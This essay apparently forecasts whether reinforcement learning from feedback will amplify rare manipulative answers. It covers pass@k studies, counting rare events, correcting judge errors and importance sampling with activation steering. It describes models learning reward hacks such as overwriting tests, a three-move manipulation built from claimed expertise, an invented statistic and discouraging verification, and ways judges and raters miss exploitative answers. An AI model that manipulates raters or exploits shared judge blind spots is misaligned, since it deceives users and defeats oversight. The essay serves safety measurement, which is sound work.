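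A behaviour that hasn't appeared in the starting model's samples is still possible. To choose a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too, though it may be tiny. A model that picked uniformly from 100,000 tokens would write a given 100-token answer once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts on average. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even such a model would eventually produce a correct solution, but nobody could draw that many samples. Forecasters therefore have to estimate whether the planned run is likely to sample the behaviour.

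Sampling settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences between tokens' probabilities, and a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the second to about 1 in 2,100, and top-p then removes it. Rollouts drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation would include it one time in a hundred. A developer who used common evaluation settings could therefore record a rate of zero for a behaviour that training would soon reinforce.

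### Evidence that training concentrates existing answers

If reinforcement learning only made existing answers more frequent, a large enough sample from the starting model would contain everything that training could make common. Researchers have tested this mainly on tasks with checkable answers, using a measure called pass@k. For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, this is

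$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average over many problems is the share that a model can be expected to solve within *k* attempts.

Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) falls from 99.9% to 50%, because the trained model can solve only one of the two problems.

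Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better at small *k* in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the starting models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128. The starting models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the starting model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer followed from valid reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent run with Qwen3-14B, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

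Pass@k measures whether a model solves problems, not which methods it uses. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) examined the methods directly. They invented an arithmetic puzzle and fine-tuned copies of a small model on worked solutions that reasoned forwards, backwards, or in a random mixture of the two. All three versions solved about 80% of the easier puzzles. After reinforcement learning on harder ones, the version trained on both methods reached at least 95%, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The other two stopped at about 60% and 50%. No new method appeared in any run. Although the three starting models had the same success rate, a developer could have told them apart by counting the methods each one used.

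Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reproduced much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without training. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power, which makes likely answers likelier, and sampled approximately from the resulting distribution. Single answers were nearly as accurate as those of a GRPO-trained model, and on some tasks more accurate. This supports the view that the ability was already present in the starting model. However, the method would be a poor way to preview rater exploitation, because it favours answers that are already likely, whether or not a rater would reward them, and would make a manipulation that appears in 1 in 10,000 samples even rarer.

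### Runs that extended a model's reach

Several results from 2026 suggest otherwise. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO directly to copies saved during pretraining. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, GRPO raised the pass@1 of a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%, and its pass@32 also rose. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy on example solutions before reinforcement learning, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing.

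That can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs also started from pretrained models without fine-tuning and still showed narrowing. Those models had finished pretraining, and some of the crossings came at values of *k* well above 32, the largest value Bansal and colleagues tested. Models usually go through instruction tuning before feedback training, so the narrowing case may be the more typical one.

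Bansal and colleagues also found that, across their saved copies, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally meant a higher pass@k afterwards. But some runs from the earliest copies failed, depending only on the random seed, and the published gains come from the runs that worked. Two runs from the 4-billion-token copy had almost identical training rewards, yet one improved substantially on the test problems while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. No measurement of the starting model could have predicted this difference, because both runs started from the same copy.

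*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes a model that searches a document collection over many steps before it answers. The researchers trained it in rounds on synthetic questions with reference answers. On a biomedical report-writing task, a single attempt by the model after three rounds matched the starting model's best of eight attempts, and the trained model's best of two beat the starting model's best of 16.

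*KARL* also tracked questions from a second search task. Of the questions that the starting model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new capability, but that claim is too strong. A model with a 3% chance of solving a question fails 16 times in a row about 61% of the time, and would solve about 39% of such questions at least once in another 16 attempts without any training. The improvement in the best-of-*k* scores is better evidence, but those scores also stop at 16 attempts. *KARL* does establish that 16 samples per prompt are far too few to list what training can bring out.

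Training does seem more likely to extend what a model can do on tasks with several steps, as Yue and colleagues had suggested it might. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use. With reinforcement learning, the model solved a net four more problems when each search depended on the result of the last, but there was no effect on pure reasoning. The paper still describes this as reweighting, because training can only find successful strategies that the starting model occasionally produces. The training objective also matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different objective that, unlike GRPO, kept pass@k above the starting model's in most tests, even at very large *k*.

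Part of the dispute is therefore about how many samples to draw before calling a solution new. One that appears once in 100,000 attempts will probably be missing from 128 samples, but will almost certainly appear in a million. The useful quantity for a forecast is the lowest starting rate from which a particular training run can succeed, which depends on the run's prompts, rewards and number of rollouts.

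### Assembling a behaviour from its parts

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether a developer can predict the results of training from the parts of a solution that a model has already mastered. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned three small models until each performed either operation almost perfectly, without showing them a problem that combined the two. None of the models then solved a combined problem in 9,600 attempts (64 on each of 150 test problems). Qu trained the models with GRPO for 150 updates, rewarding only fully correct solutions.

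Two of the models learned nothing, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 47.6%. Qu found in its logs that before training it had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. Six successes in 128,000 attempts would be a rate of about 1 in 21,000, which was apparently enough for the model to learn. Measuring only the test problems had missed these successes.

Mastering the parts was therefore not enough when only complete solutions earned a reward. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the parts improves a prediction based on complete solutions. Testing the parts separately can also understate what a model can do. Some models that had seen the second operation only inside combined problems scored close to zero on that operation alone, yet used it correctly in complete solutions.

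However, raters may reward parts of a behaviour even if the whole never appears in the samples. Suppose a manipulation needs three moves: the answer claims expertise, cites an invented statistic, and tells the user that there is no time to check. Each move appears in 1% of the starting model's answers. If the moves are independent, all three appear together in one answer in a million. A run of 76,800 rollouts would have a 7% chance of producing the complete manipulation at least once, but a single step of 256 rollouts would contain each move two or three times. If each move wins some extra approval by itself, training can reinforce all three from the start.

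| Rate of each move | Rate of all three together | Expected number in 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 1 in 125 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 32 |
| 90% | 73% | 187 |

Once each move has reached 20%, the model combines them into the complete manipulation about twice per step. Training can then reward the manipulation directly, even though it never appeared in the starting model's samples.

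The formula for ideal training leaves out this route, so it makes a reward for only the complete manipulation look more dangerous than rewards for its parts. If the complete manipulation earns three points and its parts earn nothing, a β of 4.6 would raise it from 1 in a million to about half of all answers, compared with only one in eight if each move earns one point. But a real run has to sample the complete manipulation before it can reinforce it, and rewards for the parts make that far easier.

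Experiments with partial rewards have had mixed results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with about a 0.5% chance of producing a target sequence failed to learn it from an all-or-nothing reward. With a reward for partial progress, it produced the sequence nearly 50% of the time. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), none of the model's initial attempts at a set of programming problems passed every test. Rewarding each test passed raised the rate of full success to just under 1% before progress stalled. The researchers then switched to rewarding only full success, and the model eventually solved nearly all the problems.

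*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found that denser rewards did not help a model that never solved a graph-search task, but adding easier examples to the training set did. Feedback training may include easier examples by accident, because some users will accept a claim after one persuasive move while others need three. A developer should look first at prompts from the users who are easiest to persuade.

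Partial rewards can also leave a model stuck producing only parts of a behaviour. In another experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the average reward rose to about 0.6 while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Likewise, if a claim of expertise is enough to win approval, training gives the model no incentive to add the invented statistic.

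A developer should therefore measure the rewarded parts as well as the finished behaviour. For each move, the developer should measure its starting rate, its reward gap when it occurs alone, and its reward gap when the other moves are already present. The developer should also check whether the moves are independent. Qu proposes giving a model the first steps of a solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the moves come in a fixed order, a developer could draw 10,000 answers, keep the hundred or so that make the first move, and continue each from that point a hundred times. Repeating this for the third move would bring the total to about 30,000 samples, whereas collecting a hundred complete manipulations without this method would take about 100 million. The method only works for moves that someone has already identified.

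### From checkable answers to persuasion

All these experiments used a program or a reference answer to judge success. The result would carry over to persuasion across several turns only if raters rewarded the early moves before the later ones were common. This is plausible if they rate each reply, since flattery in the first turn can please them whatever comes next. If they rate only the finished conversation, the early moves are credited with its final score, similar to how *KARL* gives every segment of a long search the reward of the whole. An early move would then become more common only if it raised the final rating on average, including in the many conversations where the later moves never came.

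The moves would also have to keep adding to each other's effect. A user who believes an invented statistic may become suspicious when told not to check it, and the complete manipulation would then get a lower rating than its parts would separately. Experiments with code can't show how often this happens, because a test suite has no equivalent of suspicion.

The rates are harder to define in a conversation, because the model's second move depends on the person's reply to the first. Someone who has accepted a claim of expertise may ask for figures, which makes an invented statistic much more likely than 1%. Multiplying the separate rates would then badly underestimate how often the whole sequence occurs. To measure the sequence properly, a developer would need real people, or simulated users who respond to each move as people do. Williams and colleagues' simulated users elicited manipulation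 over several turns, but the study counted whole problematic conversations, so we can't tell from it whether the separate moves were already present before training.

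## Counting rare manipulative answers

### What a sample can establish

The most direct way to measure a starting rate is to draw *n* answers from the starting model and count how many show the behaviour. If the answers are independent and each has the same probability *p* of showing it, the count follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval for *p* excludes any value that would give a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, and any value that would give a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time. One example in 10,000 answers gives an interval of 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, and ten examples give 4.8 to 18 per 10,000.

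When a behaviour is very rare, a sample of *n* answers often contains no examples of it. If the behaviour's true rate is *p*, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* answers contain no examples, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

Finding no manipulative answers in 10,000 is therefore still consistent with a true rate of 3 in 10,000. Deng and colleagues' runs averaged about 59,000 rollouts, and at that rate a run of that length would contain about 18 manipulative answers even if the rate never rose. It is unclear whether 18 examples are enough for the behaviour to take hold. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, every trick that took hold had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. But in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, overwriting the test took hold in as few as 80 steps, which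 would have contained only about 18 examples at the trick's measured starting rate.

A developer would need to sample about 177,000 answers and find no manipulative ones to show that a 59,000-rollout run would draw fewer than one manipulative answer on average at the starting rate. That is three times as many answers as the run itself draws, though sampling an answer takes less compute than training on it.

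Lyu and colleagues worked at nearly this scale. They found 19 tricks in 174,760 answers, a rate of 1.1 in 10,000, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.7. In a training run without planted tricks, they found five in 76,800 rollouts. The earlier rate predicts about eight, but chance easily explains the difference. In this case at least, the count made before training matched what the run sampled.

### When the judge makes mistakes

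A program can recognise a lone bracket, but detecting a manipulative answer requires a judge that can read it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is manipulative, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 answers, it will flag on average about 0.9 manipulative answers and 100 others. The apparent rate would be 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be manipulative.

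| Innocent answers wrongly flagged | Flags in 10,000 answers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 8% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 11.4% | 1,141 | 0.08% |

The last row uses a measured value. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model that judges deception flagged as deceptive 11.4% of the answers that a majority of human annotators considered honest.

The standard correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening. If *s* is the share of real cases that the judge catches, *f* the share of innocent answers that it wrongly flags, and *a* the share of all answers that it flags, the estimated true rate is

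$$\frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

In the example this is (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89, or exactly 1 in 10,000. But the developer has to estimate *f* from answers that people have labelled, and a tiny error in *f* causes a large error in the corrected rate. If the developer estimates *f* at 0.8% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is about 23 times the true rate. If the estimate is 1.2%, the corrected rate is negative.

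Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that shows how many labels the correction needs. When the judge has read an unlimited number of answers and the behaviour is rare, the standard error of the corrected rate is close to

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of innocent answers that people have labelled. With 1,000 labels, the 95% margin is 0.7 percentage points either way, about 70 times the rate being measured. Shrinking the margin to 1 in 10,000 takes about 4.8 million labels. Anyone who had labelled that many randomly drawn answers would have found some 480 real cases on the way and would not need the judge.

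The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled answers as on the new ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different problem, calls this "plausible but untested". If the judge wrongly flags 1.1% of the starting model's innocent answers and 1.0% of those in the labelled set, the corrected rate is twelve times too high. A judge's error rate can differ much more than this between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges of harmful content on balanced sets of harmful and harmless answers. One judge was right 45% of the time on a Llama model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on a Gemma model's.

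When a judge flags nothing, the correction formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on a food-ordering assistant that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. The check failed mainly because it did not use what the judge had written, so the case is weak evidence about how well judges detect defects.

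Having people read every flagged answer is more practical. In the example, that means reading about 100 of the 10,000 answers. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) checks every flag for its rarest behaviours and multiplies the flag rate by the share of flags that hold up, but it uses a language model as the checker and doesn't compare the model's verdicts with human ones. Checking the flags removes false ones without an estimate of *f*, but it can't recover cases that the judge missed. The paper also checked 30 unflagged answers from the original model for missed cases. By the rule of three, even a clean result would have allowed misses in up to 10% of unflagged answers.

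A better way to estimate how many cases the judge misses is to plant known examples among the answers and count how many it flags. If it catches a share *s* of them, and people confirm no unplanted case among *n* answers, the upper bound on the rate becomes 3/(*sn*). For example, if the judge misses half of the cases and none are confirmed in 10,000 answers, the rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

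One flagged answer per prompt is weak evidence of manipulation when the sample is large. With 10,000 answers per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 will produce at least one false flag on 63% of prompts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on heavy sampling looked like the most successful of those compared on one model, but it was the least successful after the researchers allowed for false flags.

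### How well judges detect sycophancy and deception

*PersistBench* (2026) compared a sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 answers. The judge caught 81% of the sycophantic answers, and 83% of its flags were right. Those percentages imply that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used 300 answers with three human labels each. GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 75.2% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found that a model's ratings of flattery agreed with human ratings at least as closely as human ratings agreed with one another.

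Judges of this quality can tell a model that flatters in 20% of answers from one that flatters in 60%. They are far too inaccurate to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 without further checks. Their false-positive rates may be lower in ordinary use, because test sets tend to contain many borderline answers, but they would have to be at least a thousand times lower for this.

Judges are more accurate when they have the relevant facts. *DecepEval* (2026) gives its judges the information needed to tell whether an answer misrepresents the situation, and their verdicts match those of human annotators 97% of the time. Most of the disagreements are about answers that conceal something without saying anything false.

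Two judges can both miss a manipulative answer, so their agreement doesn't rule one out. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a test of AI tutors, human reviewers checked 530 answers on which two model judges disagreed and ruled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 100 answers on which the judges agreed, and ruled 10 sycophantic that both judges had passed.

### Answers that fool the rater and the judge

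These accuracy figures are averages over many answers. Exploitative answers are the ones that fool the rater, so a judge with the same weaknesses will miss more of them than its average accuracy suggests. In the extreme case, a developer uses the same model with the same instructions as both rater and judge. Every answer that exploits the rater then passes the judge, and the count is zero however common the behaviour is.

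Language models share weaknesses with people. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions to math problems. All 14 models it tested as judges were susceptible and often gave these solutions inflated scores. Models also share weaknesses with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

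A panel of model judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Models are not always worse at judging their own answers. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged sycophancy more accurately in another model's answers than in its own, while GPT-5 Mini did the reverse.

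Developers need a way to check answers that does not depend on anyone being hard to fool. When the correct answer is known, a program can do this. Lyu and colleagues' answer checker agreed with a blind human audit on 195 of 200 answers, and all five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the idea to conversations between a company's agent and a customer. It first uses a neutral question to confirm that the model knows what the customer is owed. This separates deception from ignorance, although a forecast should count both. It then counts a false claim only if the judge's quotation matches a line in the transcript. Known answers give the cleanest counts, but they miss flattery and selective truth, and a model may behave differently on quiz questions than on requests for advice.

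Expert review covers more kinds of manipulation but takes much longer. For *LH-Deception* (2025), an expert took three hours to review one transcript of 16 rounds, or about 11 minutes per judgement. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 answers would take about 1,900 hours, while reviewing only 100 flagged answers would take about 19. Experts also miss things. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In nearly all the disagreements, one of the two had missed a real defect.

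The third option is to judge each answer twice, once under the raters' normal conditions and once with more time and better information. This measures rater exploitation most directly, because an answer that passes the first judgement and fails the second is exploitation by definition. Answers that the raters reject don't need the second judgement, because they earn no approval. A rater's own confidence can't replace the second judgement, since Wen and colleagues' reviewers confidently approved wrong answers after training. The drawback is that this method needs a large sample, as 500 double judgements with no exploitation would only show that the rate is below 0.6%.

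I would use known answers for the large count and double judgements on a smaller sample to find what the large count misses. The answers caught by double judgement also make the best planted examples, because they have already fooled someone. Examples written on instruction may be too easy to detect. The probe that detected deliberately planted sabotage, for instance, failed on Wen and colleagues' model.

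### Which prompts to sample

The rule of three assumes independent answers, but answers to the same prompt are not independent samples of the model's behavior across prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred elicits a manipulation half the time and the others never do, so the average rate is 0.5%. A developer who picks 100 prompts at random and draws 100 answers to each has a 37% chance of picking none of the risky prompts. The developer would then find no manipulative answers in 10,000 and, using the rule of three, wrongly conclude that the rate is below 0.03%. Drawing one answer to each of 10,000 random prompts would produce about 50 manipulative answers.

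If a sample has several answers per prompt, the interval should account for this grouping. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had repeated comparisons from the same scientific papers, so it calculated its intervals by resampling whole papers. The equivalent here is to resample whole prompts. If the sample contains no manipulative answers, resampling always gives zero, so the developer should instead apply the rule of three to the number of prompts. With 100 such prompts, up to about 3% of prompts could still be risky.

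An accurate average can still hide the prompts that matter for training. Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them and compared 12 pairs of runs, each with one run on hard problems and one on easy ones. A trick took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and never on the easy ones. On easy problems, some tricks failed to spread even though the judge would reward them up to 9.4 times per step at the starting rate. On hard problems, one spread from 1.9 rewards per step. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. In feedback training, requests that an honest answer usually satisfies may differ in a similar way from requests where the honest answer is disappointing, so a developer should report a separate rate for each.

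### Settings that change the count

Sampling at a temperature above 1 exaggerates a rare behaviour, just as a temperature below 1 can hide it. If a behaviour depends on one choice between two tokens and has a rate of 1 in 10,000 at a temperature of 1, its rate at 1.2 is about 1 in 2,200. Raising the temperature is a reasonable way to find out what to look for, but the resulting count overstates the starting rate. Lyu and colleagues measured at a temperature of 1 without truncation because their training runs sampled that way.

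Wording can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful answers from 2 in 10,000 to 45%. This is an extreme case, selected for its size, and complying with a harmful request is different from misleading a rater. Still, a developer who tidies users' prompts before measuring could easily change the result.

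The count also depends on the cut-off applied to the judge's scores. Angell and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic if a judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 for sycophancy and at least 50 for coherence. *PersistBench*'s judge gave the same score as the human annotator on only 54% of answers, though it was within one point on 84%, so moving a cut-off by one point could change a rate considerably.

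Even brief fine-tuning can make an earlier count out of date. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 2,000 examples, 4% of which contained a trick that had appeared in at most about 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers. After fine-tuning, the trick appeared in about 4% of answers.

### A sampling protocol

1. Define the behaviour so that a reviewer can apply the definition, for example "wrong on a point that the user relies on, and approved by the run's raters". Fix the judge's cut-off before drawing any answers.
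2. Copy the starting checkpoint, system prompt, chat format, temperature, truncation and length limit from the training configuration.
3. Group the run's prompts by how often honest answers win approval and, where possible, by what the users reward. Pick prompts at random within each group and draw one answer to each. A bound of 3 in 10,000 for a group takes 10,000 prompts from that group.
4. Collect the raters' verdict on each answer, or the reward model's score if the run will use one. Check answers against known facts where they exist. Elsewhere, use judges that differ from the rater, and pass an answer to human reviewers if any judge flags it.
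5. Before the judges see the answers, mix in at least 30 examples that people approved in a hurry and rejected after careful review. Record how many of them survive both the judges and the reviewers.
6. Have two people review every flag independently and without a time limit. Don't tell them which answers are planted, and have them settle disagreements together.
7. For each prompt with a confirmed case, draw several hundred more answers and try a few rewordings. Report these results separately, because adding them to the main sample would inflate the average.
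8. Report the number of answers, the confirmed cases and the interval for each group, then multiply the upper bound by the number of rollouts planned for that group.

Suppose all 59,000 rollouts in a run use one group of prompts, and 10,000 answers from that group contain no confirmed case of manipulation. If the process catches 24 of 30 planted examples, the upper bound on the rate of manipulative answers is 3.75 in 10,000, or 22 in the run. But with only 30 planted examples, the true catch rate could plausibly be only 61%, which would raise the bound to 4.9 in 10,000, or 29 in the run. Halving that bound would take another 10,000 answers without a confirmed case.

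## Estimating rarer events by importance sampling

Estimating the rate of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers means judging tens of thousands of answers, nearly all of them without the behaviour. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers to judge. A developer alters the starting model so that it shows the behaviour often, samples answers from this altered *proposal model*, and weights each answer to correct for the alteration.

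### The estimator

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer *y* under the starting model and $\tilde\pi(y)$ its probability under the proposal model. Let *g(y)* be 1 if the judge counts *y* as the behaviour and 0 if not. From *k* answers drawn from the proposal model, the estimated starting rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(y_i)\,\frac{\pi_0(y_i)}{\tilde\pi(y_i)}$$

The developer can calculate both probabilities by running the finished answer through each model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal model as under the other model counts as a thousandth of an answer.

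The proposal model draws *y* with probability $\tilde\pi(y)$, and each draw of *y* contributes $\pi_0(y)/\tilde\pi(y)$, so its average contribution is $\pi_0(y)$. Summing these averages over all answers that show the behaviour gives the starting rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided the proposal model can produce every such answer that the starting model can. But an unbiased estimate is only right on average over many repetitions, and a developer usually runs the procedure once.

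### How an unbiased estimate can be ten times too low

Suppose a model misleads raters in 10 of every 100,000 answers, leaving out a serious drawback in 9 of them and flattering the user in 1. The developer knows only about the flattery and builds a proposal model that flatters the user in half of its answers. In that model, omissions happen to fall to 1 in a million answers.

In a batch of 1,000 answers from the proposal model, about 500 flatter the user. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate comes to 1 in 100,000. The batch has a 99.9% chance of containing no omission, in which case this estimate is ten times too low. In about one batch in 1,000, a single omission with a weight of 90 raises the estimate to 9%, which is 900 times too high. Averaging the many low estimates with the rare, very high ones gives the correct 1 in 10,000.

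Nothing in a typical batch reveals the problem. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000, which looks precise. If all the flattering answers have similar weights, the *effective sample size* (the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative) also looks adequate. The weights of all answers should average 1, and without the omitted answers they average 0.99991. In a batch of 1,000, the chance variation in that average is about 350 times as large as the shortfall.

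Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here *r* is the share of the proposal model's answers that show the behaviour, and the chi-square divergence χ² measures how much the mix of such answers differs from the mix in the starting model. In the example *r* is one half, so the first term is 1, but χ² is about 405,000 and the bracket comes to about 810,000. For the unaltered starting model the bracket is about 10,000, so using the proposal model takes 81 times as many samples as plain counting. If the proposal model had kept the starting model's proportions, with 45% omissions and 5% flattery, the bracket would be 1, and 1,000 answers would give the rate to within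 about 3%.

A developer can't reliably estimate χ² from the proposal model's own answers, because the proposal model hardly ever draws the answers that contribute most to it. Drawing a tenth of the answers from the starting model would cap the weights at 10, but a batch of 1,000 would still contain no omissions 99% of the time. Adding a second proposal model that produces omissions would solve the problem. With half of the answers from each proposal model, the standard error falls to about 5% of the rate. However, the developer has to know that omissions exist before building the second model.

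The surest check is a large sample drawn directly from the starting model. A sample of 50,000 answers should contain about five misleading ones, whereas the faulty estimate predicts at most one. However, this check takes much of the work that importance sampling was meant to save.

### Steering a model towards the behaviour

Angell and colleagues build proposal models by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. For sycophancy, they ask the target model (the model whose sycophancy rate they want to estimate) the same questions under two system prompts, one that encourages sycophancy and one that only asks for helpfulness. A judge discards incoherent answers and any that don't fit their prompt. At each layer of the network, the researchers average the activity over each set of answers, then subtract the helpful average from the sycophantic one to get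 a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activity at one layer makes the model more sycophantic.

A larger multiple produces the behaviour more often but moves the proposal model further from the target, which makes the weights less even. Angell and colleagues reduce this mismatch in two ways. The first is to blend the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each token. With an equal blend, each token can at most double an answer's weight, so the weight is always finite, but 20 tokens can still multiply it by about a million.

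The other option is to steer only the opening tokens and let the target model finish the answer. Tokens after the switch don't affect the weight, because both models give them the same probability. This matters a lot in long answers. Suppose the logarithm of each steered token's probability ratio varies independently with a variance of 0.1. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal, 1,000 answers with 10 steered tokens are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones, while 1,000 answers with 100 steered tokens are equivalent to less than one. Switching back should work well for agreement, which often shows in the first sentence, but less well for a misleading claim near the end of a long answer, which the unsteered model may never make.

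The strength of steering, the amount of blending and the switching point still have to be chosen. The ideal proposal model would produce only answers that show the behaviour, in the target model's own proportions. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to the starting rate, so one sample would be enough. Sampling from this ideal model would require having already solved the problem, so Angell and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method* to look for the closest available setting. They draw answers under many randomly chosen settings and weight them towards the target model. They then pick the setting that makes the weighted examples of the behaviour most probable. They can score a new setting by recalculating the probabilities of existing answers, without drawing more.

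The search can miss the same behaviors that the estimate misses. If no setting produces omissions, they never enter the score, and the method will choose the setting that works best for flattery.

### Checking the estimates against direct counts

Angell and colleagues tested the method mainly on 313 harmful requests and five instruction-tuned models. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each request directly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them across the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some answers may have been wrongly flagged as harmful, but the results suggest that safety training often leaves a behaviour rare without removing it.

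The researchers then used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal setting per model, and drew 1,000 answers to each request from that proposal model. The estimates generally agreed with the direct counts. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers (500 or 1,000 instead of 10,000), and that 500 can be enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. These figures exclude the answers used to build and choose the proposal model, though that extra sampling is spread over many requests.

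The reference counts are least reliable at the low rates that matter most here. The smallest nonzero rate that 10,000 answers can give is 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left requests with a zero count out of the comparison. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of a nonzero count, which would overstate its rate at least tenfold. Leaving out the zeros also excludes any request for which importance sampling found a substantial rate and direct sampling found nothing. If under-coverage made the estimate for one request ten times too low, the error would be hard to distinguish from ordinary scatter, although the same error across many requests should have been visible.

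Some of the published estimates are far too low for these counts to test, such as a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The evidence is better for high rates. Angell and colleagues sampled 200 answers directly for each of the rewordings with the highest estimated rates, and the share that were harmful agreed with the estimates.

### Sycophancy in two models

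The experiment closest to rater exploitation estimates how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give sycophantic answers. Each of the 20 prompts leads the model towards a particular answer, and none contains a harmful request. In one, the user says that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and counterproductive, and asks whether the model agrees. The judge counted Llama's answer as sycophantic when it began by saying that many people share the user's opinion and went on to describe the schedule's limitations, but not when it offered arguments on both sides.

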